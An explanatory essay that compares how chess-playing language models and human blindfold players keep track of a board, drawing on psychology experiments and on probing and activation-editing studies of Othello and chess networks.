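The Leela network alone has a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). The 514 in that headline is the rating of an early version of Queen after Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a text list of the pieces and their squares, which contained the same information about the position. The fair comparison is with 1782, the early version's rating with Leela, rather than with the finished Queen's rating.

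Even the 514 rating doesn't really measure playing strength, because any model that lost all 32 of its games received it. The weakest opponent was rated 1978. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would expect to score about 0.03 points in total from those games, and one rated 1400 about a third of a point, so either could easily have lost them all.

The early version avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of puzzles, compared with 9.7% without Leela. A version that kept Leela but skipped the training on questions about the board did so in only 1.3%. Leela's detailed internal representation was therefore almost useless to a language model that had not learned to use it.

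Even the finished Queen sometimes described positions badly. GPT-5.6-Sol rated the use of chess concepts in Queen's explanations at 2.76 out of 5, and in its own at 3.61. Sol may have favoured its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that Queen mentions patterns that are not on the board.

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, found a similar benefit from direct access to Leela's activations. They trained two versions of a language model and gave both a text summary of Leela's assessment. The version that also received Leela's activations did better on all six tasks, which included predicting human moves and writing commentary. Both versions could request the legal moves from a software tool, so neither had to work out legality itself.

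### What recognition works on

Human chess players recognise patterns in a position by relying on a representation of the board, and when they look ahead they have to update it before they can recognise anything new. Even SEEK requires a board representation, because nobody can evaluate a future position without representing it. It would therefore make little sense to ask whether a master uses pattern recognition or a board representation.

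For a language model, the corresponding question is whether it recognises patterns in the text of a game or in an internal board that each move updates. A model that relies on the text may continue a familiar sequence of moves without registering that a bishop has left b5. Play based on an internal board could depend just as heavily on experience and still be legal. The definition of pattern matching used so far, choosing a move without working it out from the board state, covers only recognition from the text.

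A model's reliance on familiar patterns is weak evidence against an internal board model, because chess masters rely on them too and recall positions much less well when the pieces are shuffled. But a master looking at a shuffled board still knows how a bishop moves. The general-purpose models that Pleiss and colleagues tested played more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, even though the FEN listed where every piece stood. Experience with similar positions had apparently helped them obey the rules as well as choose between legal moves.

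## How people keep track of a board and when they play illegal moves

Even grandmasters have played illegal moves, at least in fast games, though a common argument against language models is that no competent human does. At the 2017 World Blitz Championship, Ernesto Inarkiev was in check against Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, and made a knight move that gave check to Carlsen but left his own king in check. Carlsen could see the whole board and still moved his king away without objecting. Inarkiev then claimed that Carlsen's reply was illegal, and an arbiter awarded him the game before the chief arbiter reversed the decision.

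### Penalties and missing records

Under FIDE's *Article 7*, a player who makes a second illegal move in a standard tournament game loses, unless the opponent could not give checkmate by any series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. Until the end of 2017, a single illegal move lost a rapid or blitz game if the arbiter intervened or the opponent stopped the clock, according to *New FIDE Laws of Chess for Blitz, Rapid Still Not Perfect*. The first offence in these games now brings only a time penalty, which is one minute in blitz according to ChessManager's *Everything about Illegal moves and Irregularities in Chess*.

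Arbiters' records of these penalties would be a poor guide to how often people try to play illegal moves. ChessBase's *Illegal moves and irregularities* explains that an illegal move is complete only when the player presses the clock, so a player who notices the mistake in time avoids the penalty. FIDE also penalises castling with two hands and pressing the clock without moving as if they were illegal moves, though neither shows any confusion about the position.

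Published games normally contain only legal moves, because chess websites refuse illegal ones and tournament arbiters restore the earlier position after one is played. Game databases therefore don't show how often people attempt illegal moves. The main studies of blindfold chess counted misplaced pieces or blunders, not illegal moves. Calculating a human rate comparable to a model's illegal-move rate would require a record of every attempted move, including rejected ones.

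Beginners probably make more illegal moves than experts, but the evidence is thin. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports that researchers know little about how beginners think. A coach writing for ChessBase describes a ten-year-old girl who was short of time when she promoted a pawn and put a queen of the wrong colour on the board. She noticed the mistake when she looked at the board again. Picking up the wrong piece doesn't suggest that she had lost track of the game.

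### Matching the conditions

A person at a board can look at it before every move, while a model that receives only a list of moves has to work out the position, so comparing the two is unfair to the model. The closest human counterpart is someone playing blindfold, meaning without seeing the pieces, though not necessarily with covered eyes.

| What the person does | Closest test for a model | Main remaining difference |
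|---|---|---|
| Looks at the board | Gives a FEN every turn | The model has to read the position from a line of text |
| Plays blindfold | Gives the moves of the game | The model can refer back to every earlier move |
| Imagines future moves while looking at the board | Gives a FEN and several further moves | The person also has to choose which moves to imagine |

Blindfold players usually get less information than the model. Hearst (2011) reports in *After 64 Years* that when the German player Marc Lang set a world record by playing 46 blindfold games at once, his screen showed only the latest move in a game. Rules for top blindfold tournaments, reproduced in The Chesspedia's *Blindfold Chess*, forbid players to write down the moves. A model given a game in PGN notation, however, has the whole record of moves available on every turn.

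A fair comparison also has to account for the player's skill. Lang won 25 of the 46 games, drew 19 and lost 2, but he was a master rated around 2300 who had prepared for months. Few people who know the rules could do anything similar.

Small error rates are hard to estimate even from flawless performances by experts. *Working Together* (2015) reports that Lang and the grandmaster Timur Gareyev played a seven-game blindfold display together without an illegal move. If those games averaged 25 moves, the pair made 175 moves. A player who made illegal moves 0.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's rate on the Lichess scale, would have about a 42% chance of playing 175 moves without an illegal one.

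### Following a game without seeing the board

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma began a series of experiments on blindfold chess. Players heard moves read aloud in chess notation, or saw them one at a time on a screen, and had to keep track of the position. *The mind's eye in blindfold chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2005) reviews the results.

Masters remembered positions almost perfectly whether the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. Their memory became much worse when the random moves could be illegal. According to Saariluoma, random legal moves lead only gradually to unfamiliar positions, so masters can still find familiar patterns, or chunks, while illegal moves destroy these patterns much faster.

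If masters can follow a random legal game, unfamiliarity alone is a weak explanation for a language model's failure to do so. But following an illegal game requires the same basic operation as following a legal one, moving a piece from one square to another, so a computer program that stored the contents of all 64 squares would track both equally easily. Masters find illegal games harder to follow, so good tracking in people depends partly on familiar patterns and is not a general procedure for updating a board.

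Saariluoma also found that a second task involving visual or spatial memory interfered with players while they were taking in the moves, but not later. Verbal memory mattered little. Masters did better than weaker players because of their knowledge of chess, not because they were better at forming mental images in general.

In 1997 Saariluoma and Virpi Kalakoski replaced the pieces on the screen with dots, which hardly affected players' memory. Hearing the moves instead of seeing them also made no difference. Swapping the two halves of the board made performance much worse, probably because the familiar patterns were now on the wrong squares. With more time per move, weaker players improved but did not catch up with stronger ones.

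*Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (Saariluoma and Kalakoski, 1998) describes five experiments showing that players remembered pieces that mattered to the play better than pieces that didn't. The difference disappeared when players had to count the white and black pieces instead of looking for White's best move.

Blindfold experts give similar accounts of their own play. Knott, in *Blindfold Chess*, writes that strong players imagine only as much of the board as they need, knowing they can recreate the rest. The chess master Edward Lasker said that rarely more than eight or nine squares were in focus at once. In the opening, a player may rely almost entirely on remembered sequences of moves and have little need to picture the board. This is close to pattern matching from the text of a game, although the player can work out the position when the sequence ends.

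If these accounts are accurate, it would be too strict to require a language model to represent all 64 squares equally well at every moment, since a person can know a position without having all of it in mind. But an expert who needs to know what is on a particular square can usually work it out, and a model that tracks the board should be able to do the same.

### How quickly accuracy falls

Campitelli and Gobet measured how tracking gets worse as a game goes on. They recruited eight masters and eight Class A players in Argentina, with average national ratings of 2193 and 1885. Each player followed two grandmaster games at once. For each half-move, the piece appeared on its starting square for one second and on its destination for two. The players had to rebuild both positions after 10, 30 and 50 half-moves and then repeat all the moves.

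Masters misplaced 6.0% of pieces, compared with 25.5% for Class A players. Across both groups, the error rate rose from 1.7% after 10 half-moves to 15.5% after 30 and 30.0% after 50. The groups did about equally well after 10 half-moves, when the positions were still familiar to both, and the gap widened later. At the end, masters correctly repeated 86.4% of the moves and Class A players 41.1%.

The players did not have to choose moves, so the experiment did not directly measure how often they would attempt illegal ones. Following two games at three seconds per half-move is also harder than playing one game. Even so, these Class A players were strong amateurs, and they had lost track of much of the board by move 25. Most people who play chess would probably attempt illegal moves in blindfold games of that length, even if they reliably play legal moves when they can see the board.

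The researchers also filled the screen with irrelevant pieces, which had no effect if they never moved. In a second experiment with stronger players, the irrelevant position changed during the game, and the share of pieces correctly recalled fell by 14.5 to 17.3 percentage points. The players apparently used what they saw on the screen to refresh the board they were imagining.

### Grandmasters with and without sight of the board

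The best data on blindfold play between strong players come from a tournament held every year in Monaco. Twelve grandmasters took part each time, and every pair played one rapid game with the pieces visible and one blindfold game at nearly the same speed. In the blindfold games, each player saw only an empty board on a computer screen.

In a 2003 study, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games from the 1993 to 1998 Monaco tournaments, which allowed less than 30 seconds per move, with classical games between the same players, which allowed about three minutes. A computer checked the moves for blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet reports their results and challenges their interpretation. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*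 (2010), Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic repeated the analysis of the Monaco games with a newer program and added later tournaments.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst found significantly fewer blunders in classical games than in either kind of fast game, rapid or blindfold. The difference between those two was not significant. They got the same pattern when they counted only errors of at least 3, 6 or 9 pawns, and when they compared the size of the errors. They concluded that having time to look ahead matters more to grandmasters than pattern-recognition theories had implied.

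Gobet drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the time in rapid games but made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that the increase should have been larger if their strength had depended mainly on search. He also objected that the statistical test treated moves in the same game as independent and that a few players could have made most of the blunders. In the blindfold games, players may also have chosen safer moves because they couldn't see the board, which would affect the blunder comparison.

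The later tournaments provide stronger evidence that grandmasters blunder more when playing blindfold. From 2002 to 2007, they made 44% more blunders per move in blindfold games than in rapid games, a highly significant difference. In the earlier games, Jeremic and colleagues found 25% more. That difference was significant per move (p = 0.035) but not per game (p = 0.108), partly because blindfold games were shorter. The gap grew mainly because grandmasters had become better at rapid chess, while their blindfold play had not clearly improved.

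Still, playing blindfold hurt the grandmasters much less than working without a FEN hurt Doubao-Seed-1.6 in *ChessArena*. The model chose a legal move only about half as often from the game record as from a FEN. The grandmasters had no record to consult, yet fewer than 1% of their blindfold moves were blunders.

This comparison has a serious weakness because it counts blunders rather than illegal moves. Under the rules in The Chesspedia, if a blindfold player enters an illegal move, the computer displays "Illegal move, make another move" and the game continues. The rules list no penalty or limit on attempts. Any rejected moves would be missing from the published games, so the blunder counts don't measure how often grandmasters tried to play illegal moves. Players also learn from a rejection that their picture of the board is wrong somewhere, which may prevent a later blunder.

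Some blunders have the same cause as an illegal move. *Errare humanum est* (Gobet, 2018) describes a 1956 game in which the future world champion Tigran Petrosian was winning but failed to see that his queen was attacked, and he resigned when his opponent captured it. The rules allow a player to leave a queen under attack, but not a king, so the same kind of oversight involving his king would have produced an illegal move.

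### Pieces that stay in the mind after they are gone

The Soviet grandmaster Nikolai Krogius used the term "retained image" for a piece that stays in a player's imagined position after it should have disappeared. In Gobet's example, a player calculating several moves ahead defends against a bishop that has already left the board in that line. A similar mistake can happen when a piece has moved but is still on the board. Suppose Black is considering 3...c6 in reply to 3.Bb5+ and imagines the bishop retreating to a4. If Black still pictures it on b5, that square seems occupied, and Black may miss the natural pawn move ...b5.

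Krogius's evidence came from games and players' recollections, and his explanations relied heavily on guesswork. Gobet suggests that some of these errors were ordinary lapses of attention. Blindfold players have reported similar confusion. Knott quotes the grandmaster Reuben Fine as saying that a player without a board tends to mix up the current position with earlier or later ones, for example by thinking a pawn is on a2 when it is on a3.

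Campitelli and Gobet provide better evidence in their second experiment, where they sorted misplaced pieces by the type of mistake. The most common mistake was putting a piece on a square it had occupied earlier in the same game. Players less often confused the two games they were following or copied pieces from the irrelevant position on the screen. The researchers suggest that players keep a separate template for each game but sometimes fail to update it.

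A language model that moves a bishop from b5 after it has gone to a4 seems to make the same mistake, but the cause may be different. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 used the shortcut of continuing from the square where a piece last landed. This gives the right square for a piece that has moved, provided the model uses the latest mention. It could fail after a capture, because the game record lists the capturing piece but not the captured one, so the model might try to move a piece that is no longer on the board.

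It isn't clear how many illegal moves arise this way. In Acher's games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct sometimes moved a pinned piece or jumped over another piece. Such moves could come from an outdated picture of the board or from a failure to apply the rules.

A player at a real board who misremembers a bishop as being on b5 will find the square empty when reaching for it. The outdated image is more likely to cause a bad legal move than an illegal one, because it can affect the player's calculations, but a look at the board corrects it. A blindfold player or a model writing UCI moves, however, can name an empty starting square.

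### Noticing a mistake and recovering

Experiments support some of the similarities between people and models, but the human evidence about noticing and correcting mistakes is mostly anecdotal.

| | People | Language models | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More moves to remember | Misplace more pieces | GPT-4o's written positions become less accurate | Experiments |
| Unfamiliar positions | Lose track when illegal moves break up familiar patterns | Play more illegal moves | Experiments |
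| Outdated squares | Put pieces back where they stood earlier | Can move a piece from a square it has left | Experiments on recall, anecdotes from games |
| Frequency of illegal moves | Apparently rare for experts with a board | 0.2% to 13% of first attempts in selected Lichess-scale results | Anecdotes |
| Noticing and recovering | Often realise they are lost and rebuild the position | Sometimes repeat a rejected move | Anecdotes |

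Experts often know when their memory of the position has become unreliable. The grandmaster Sergio Mariotti told Knott that a blindfold player who has forgotten where some pieces are may have to replay the game mentally from the start. While setting his 45-game blindfold record in 1947, Miguel Najdorf sometimes tricked opponents into revealing where an important piece was. To use either method, a player has to realise that they have forgotten something.

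A blindfold player who loses track of the position can take a long time to recover. Inverse's *Blindfold Chess King Reveals His Memory Tricks* describes a lapse by Gareyev when he played 48 blindfold games at once in 2016. An inexperienced opponent left her knight where a pawn could capture it, and Gareyev assumed that it must have moved. He was confused about the position until the middlegame, when he lost a piece. He had replaced what happened with what a sensible opponent would have done, which resembles a language model continuing a game with the most natural move. He did know that something was wrong, though, whereas many models don't detect such errors.

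Models often respond poorly when told that a move is illegal. Gumaan's small models, for example, repeated rejected moves in other games. Reasoning models can replay a game, as Mariotti did, but Doubao-Seed-1.6 sometimes got stuck in a loop when it tried.

The human stories probably make people look better at noticing mistakes than they are, because players can describe only the lapses they discovered. Carlsen's reply to Inarkiev shows that a world champion can miss an illegal move. A fair test would give people of different ratings the same written game records as the models, without a board, and let them type any move. It would count illegal first attempts, then tell the people and the models only that the move was illegal and record what they tried next.

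## Decoding the board from a model's activations, and testing whether the model uses it

Asking a language model where the pieces are is an unreliable way to find out whether it tracks them. GPT-4o may make mistakes in a FEN because it has trouble writing the notation, even if it has tracked the board correctly. Researchers have therefore trained small networks only on game records and tested whether they track the board, first by examining the moves they predict and then by examining the activations they compute before each prediction.

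### Asking with half a move

UCI notation gives a move's starting square before its destination, and Toshniwal and colleagues used this to test a 12-layer network. They gave it a game such as "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6" followed by only the first half of the next move, f1. The network's next token then predicts where the piece on f1 will go. That piece is a bishop, which can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network had the wrong type of piece on f1, because bishops don't move sideways, while g2 would suggest that it had missed the white pawn there.

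They also trained versions of the network on games in which some moves included a letter for the piece. When N is added to the same game, the network has to name the square of a white knight, and both f3 and b1 are correct. The test games themselves contained no such letters. The table gives the share of legal answers in 1,000 positions, each reached after 51 to 100 half-moves.

| Training games | Landing square, piece moved in the real game | Landing square, another movable piece | Location, type of piece moved in the real game | Location, another movable type |
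|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

Trained on enough games, the network located pieces almost perfectly. It was less reliable at predicting where they could move, especially when asked about a piece that the human player had not moved. Many of those pieces had legal moves but no sensible ones, so the training games contained few similar examples. Kings also made up 32% of those questions, compared with 13% of the others, and a king can easily make an illegal move into check.

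A network could answer many of these questions correctly without representing the board, by tracing a piece back through the record of moves. For example, g1f3 shows that the piece that began on g1 is now on f3, and that piece is always a knight. GPT-4.1 seemed to take this shortcut in *ChessArena*. Ruling it out requires looking inside the network.

### Othello-GPT

The method for doing so came from Othello, a game in which looking back through the record of moves is much less useful. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Later moves elsewhere can change a disc's colour many times, so the move that placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

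In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

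The researchers trained probes to find the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer. A probe is a small separate classifier that takes these activations and predicts a fact, such as whether a square is black, white or empty. Training the probe doesn't change the network. The best probe misjudged 1.7% of squares.

A powerful enough probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it misclassified at least 25.4% of squares. Most of the information that the first probe decoded must therefore have come from the network's training.

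They then edited the activations so that the probe decoded one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong predictions for that board from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. The average was 0.06 for boards that no legal game could reach, which the network cannot have learned to handle by remembering similar games. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because the next layer could otherwise restore the original colour.

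### Linear probes

A linear probe has less capacity to work out the board by itself, because it only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results:

P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the list of activations and W is a table of weights with one column for each possible answer. The product A · W gives each answer a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^(score) for each answer by the sum of e^(score) over all answers.

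Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. Linear probes trained to report black, white or empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while probes trained to report "mine" (a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is), "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6%.

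A disc recorded as "mine" is black when Black is to move and white when White is to move. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine ownership and turn so that changing either one reverses the answer. No single weighted sum can do this, so the probe failed even though the information was in the activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations at each layer to push a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

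Later studies suggest that the result doesn't depend on one network or one set of rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the board layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Probes trained on games under one set of rules could edit a network's internal board under another set almost as well as probes trained on that second set, so the networks seem to share much of their board representation across rules.

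### A board built from rules of thumb

Being able to decode the board from a network's activations doesn't show how the network computed it. A person would normally update an Othello board one move at a time, but a game can last up to 60 moves. An eight-layer network cannot make that many updates in sequence, so it has to process much of the game in parallel.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's components in 2024 found what looked like many independent rules of thumb. One was roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it. They also found 610 neurons that each responded almost only to local disc patterns that make one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network had a more compact procedure, but their best guess was that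 it did not.

One objection is that any program looks like a collection of rules of thumb when its steps run in parallel. Checking an Othello move requires looking along each line from a square, so a network that does this for every square at once will contain many local checks even if one short rule describes them all. Stronger evidence for rules of thumb is that some are wrong on their own and give correct results only in combination with others. A network built that way could track nearly every game and still fail in rare combinations, which would be consistent with Othello-GPT's occasional illegal moves.

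Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its board was fully correct. In those cases, it could not have derived the moves from the finished board. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the board still changed the moves as expected in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network apparently used both the board and some faster method.

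### Reading a chessboard

Karvonen (2024) applied these methods to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, training two networks from scratch on 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read PGN one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
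| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish's lowest level (about 1300) | 46% | 64% |
| Squares decoded correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares decoded correctly, random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |

The scores correspond to ratings of about 1270 and 1400 under the Elo formula. All 100 sampled games had diverged from the training data by move 10, so the networks were not copying whole games.

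Each square had its own linear probe with 13 possible answers, covering the six piece types on each side and an empty square. For a network with 512 activations per layer, each probe's W is a 512 by 13 table of weights. Karvonen followed the "mine" and "yours" scheme by training one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+, with Black to move, the correct answer for b5 is "opponent's bishop".

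The networks with random weights reached 75% partly because so many squares are empty. The gap between trained and random networks is wider for individual pieces. For the opponent's bishops, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 for the trained 16-layer network and 0.480 for the random one.

If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that the probes got all 64 squares right in only 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴), yet the network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Either the errors usually fell on squares that didn't matter for the next move, or the network held information that the probes missed.

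The probes worked best at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one, about three quarters of the way through each. They were less accurate in later layers, perhaps because those layers encode the next move more than the board.

### Decodable information and used information

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the board to predict moves. Researchers train the probe to predict the true position, so it learns whichever combination of activations does this best. Later layers may combine those activations differently or not use them at all. A network could in principle encode a bishop on b5 because this helps it estimate the players' strength, and then predict the next move from the recent text.

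Editing the activations is a better test, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains. If researchers change only the activations and not the list of moves, any change in the prediction must come from the edited information. The paper argues that if the new predictions also follow the rules for the edited board, this is strong evidence that the network both computes a board and uses it. The second condition matters because a large enough edit would change almost any network's predictions just by damaging it.

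### Erasing a piece

Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He then subtracted the probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, left the game record unchanged, and sampled five moves. If the network uses this information about the board, the moves should be legal on a board without that pawn. The table gives the results for 5,000 positions.

| Network | Edit | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
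|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unedited networks did badly in the last column mainly because they kept moving the missing piece. The edit changed what the networks treated as possible for other pieces too, so it did more than discourage moves from c2, which could have improved legality without involving a board. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore possible only if the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto c2. For the 8-layer network, the figure is at least 8.6%.

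The edits were imprecise. Removing the pawn on c2 also made the positions of other pawns less distinct, which may account for some of the remaining illegal moves. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position, at least one produced a legal move about 98% of the time. This is an upper limit for this kind of edit, because choosing the strength required knowing which moves were legal.

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. Editing layer 5 alone worked almost as well as editing several layers, with 85.5% of moves legal on the board without the piece. The figure was 77.2% for layer 6 and 73.4% for layer 4, and it fell further towards both ends of the network, to 7.7% for the first layer and 42.5% for the last. The unedited network reached 41.0%, so editing the last layer had almost no effect, apparently because the network had already finished using the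 board to choose its move.

### Changing the estimated skill of the players

The networks also estimated how strong the players were. A linear probe on the 16-layer network's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. This estimate helps a network predict human moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves.

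To change the network's estimate of player skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak players, then added the difference (strong minus weak) to its activations. In normal games against Stockfish's lowest level, this raised the 16-layer network's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference lowered the score to 11.9%. The edited networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time.

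The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The unedited network scored 16.7%, and increasing the estimated skill raised this to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. Much of the network's poor play apparently came from imitating the weak players that the random moves suggested, not from losing track of the board. Bad moves in strange positions are therefore weak evidence that a network has lost track of the board, especially if the moves are legal.

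### Evidence that moves ignore the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026). They trained 24 networks on six collections of UCI games, using four training methods. Each network had 12 layers and 86 million parameters, with a linear board probe attached to its last layer. On new games, between 94.7% and 99.98% of the networks' moves were legal.

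Their first test compared two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase an error fastest. One gradient was for errors in predicting the next token and the other for errors in the probe's board. The cosine distance between them is

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The cosine distance between the two gradients is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the gradients were at least 88 degrees apart on average. At 0.966, a small change to the activations that improved the decoded board would improve move prediction only about 3% as much as an equally large change aimed directly at move prediction. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two tasks relied on separate parts of the last layer's activations.

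The next test used joint training, in which half of the networks learned to predict moves and report the board at the same time. For the network trained on the smallest set of random games, this raised the accuracy of the decoded board from 84.2% to 98.3% of squares, but the share of legal moves went from 96.3% to 96.1%. For the one trained on human games from Lichess, board accuracy rose from 97.0% to almost exactly 100%, and legality stayed at about 99.8%. If poor knowledge of the board had been causing the illegal moves, better knowledge should have prevented some of them. The jointly trained Lichess network held up somewhat better after long random openings, so joint training may have helped in some cases.

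Finally, Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent choose legal moves that made the board decoded by the probe as inaccurate as possible. This opponent was often no better than a random one at forcing the network into illegal moves. When it succeeded, they checked the network's illegal move against the decoded board.

The paper defines the resulting ratio in two opposite ways. The table caption defines it as the share of these illegal moves that were *legal* on the decoded board, while the text defines it as the share that were *illegal* there. For networks trained on the larger collections, the ratio was between 2% and 19%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from these low values that the attack didn't succeed by misleading the probe, and that the probe was closer to the truth than the network's move. That follows only from the caption's definition. If only 2% to 19% of the moves had been illegal on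 the decoded board, the probe would have been wrong along with the network in at least 81% of cases.

The jointly trained networks support the same interpretation. Their probes were almost perfect on ordinary games, so a move that was illegal on the real board would usually be illegal on the decoded board too. By the caption's definition, at least 81% of the illegal moves forced from networks trained on the larger collections contradicted the board that a linear probe could decode from their activations. For networks trained on the two smallest collections, the figure was between 42% and 74%.

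### Reconciling the results

The two studies tested different layers. Balogh and Jelasity examined only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect. A network could use its board representation in the middle layers to choose a move and still carry a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the choice. We would expect near-perpendicular gradients in the last layer in that case, but also if the network never used the board at all, so the gradient test can't distinguish these possibilities.

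The gradient comparison is also limited because the probe reads the activations at the end of a move, when the network's next token is only the *starting* square of the reply. The gradients therefore don't show how the network chooses the landing square, which is where blocked paths matter most. The gradients were just as close to perpendicular in the half of the networks that learned to predict all legal moves equally. This suggests that the result doesn't arise merely because errors in move prediction reflect which legal move a player happened to prefer.

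The joint training result is harder to dismiss, because a network that predicts 98% of squares correctly must have computed most of the board somewhere. However, it might have finished computing the board only in the last layer, too late to help with the move. Attaching the probe to a middle layer during training would test this, because later layers could then use the improved board representation.

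The illegal moves that contradicted the decoded board are also compatible with Karvonen's results. A network can use a correct board and still misapply a rule, for example by playing ...Nf6 in reply to 3.Bb5+. In all of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, the most common errors included choosing a piece that had no legal moves and making moves such as jumping over another piece or putting the king next to the enemy king. These errors can come from a wrong board or a misapplied rule, whereas trying to move a piece from an empty square would be clearer evidence of a wrong board.

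The studies also used different positions. Karvonen's edits changed one piece at a time, while Balogh and Jelasity also studied games in which an opponent deliberately tried to cause errors. A network might rely on its internal board in ordinary games, but other cues might override that board in strange ones, much as Othello-GPT seemed to combine a board with faster methods.

Karvonen's experiment is the better evidence on whether a network uses its board, because it changed the board and measured the effect on the moves. At least two small chess networks do use it. Balogh and Jelasity's results are good evidence that an accurate board doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they don't establish that the board is irrelevant. Their description of the causal connection as "limited" fits the data better than their statement that the board has no causal role in most of the models. Repeating Karvonen's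 edits on the middle layers of the 24 networks Balogh and Jelasity studied would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

### Probing general-purpose models

All the chess networks above had fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained only on chess, so the results may not apply to chatbots, which are trained on far more text, only a tiny part of it about chess. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026) provides some evidence on larger models. Modenbach trained 737 linear probes on each of two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion), without training either model further on chess. Each probe was a yes-or-no classifier for one fact about the position, such as whether the player to move had a knight on f3.

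Median accuracy was about 97% for Qwen and 89% for Mistral. Modenbach balanced the test positions so that guessing would score about 50%. Both models therefore encoded a good deal of the board. Memorized openings are an unlikely explanation because the games were random.

But these numbers are not comparable to Karvonen's 99.6%. Reconstructing a position requires correct answers to all the questions. If each of Qwen's 737 probes were wrong 3.4% of the time, each position would have about 25 wrong answers on average. A board with that many errors would be a poor guide to which moves are legal, unless the model had better information than the probes could extract.

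In a sample answer printed in the paper, one of the models had to analyse a position after 18 random moves by each side, and began by listing the pieces. It put a white knight on both b7 and d6, although the knight had moved from d6 to b7. It also listed black bishops on e4 and f5, two squares that a single bishop had passed through on its way to g6, and listed nothing on g6. Leaving a piece on a square it had occupied earlier was also the most common mistake among Campitelli and Gobet's blindfold players.

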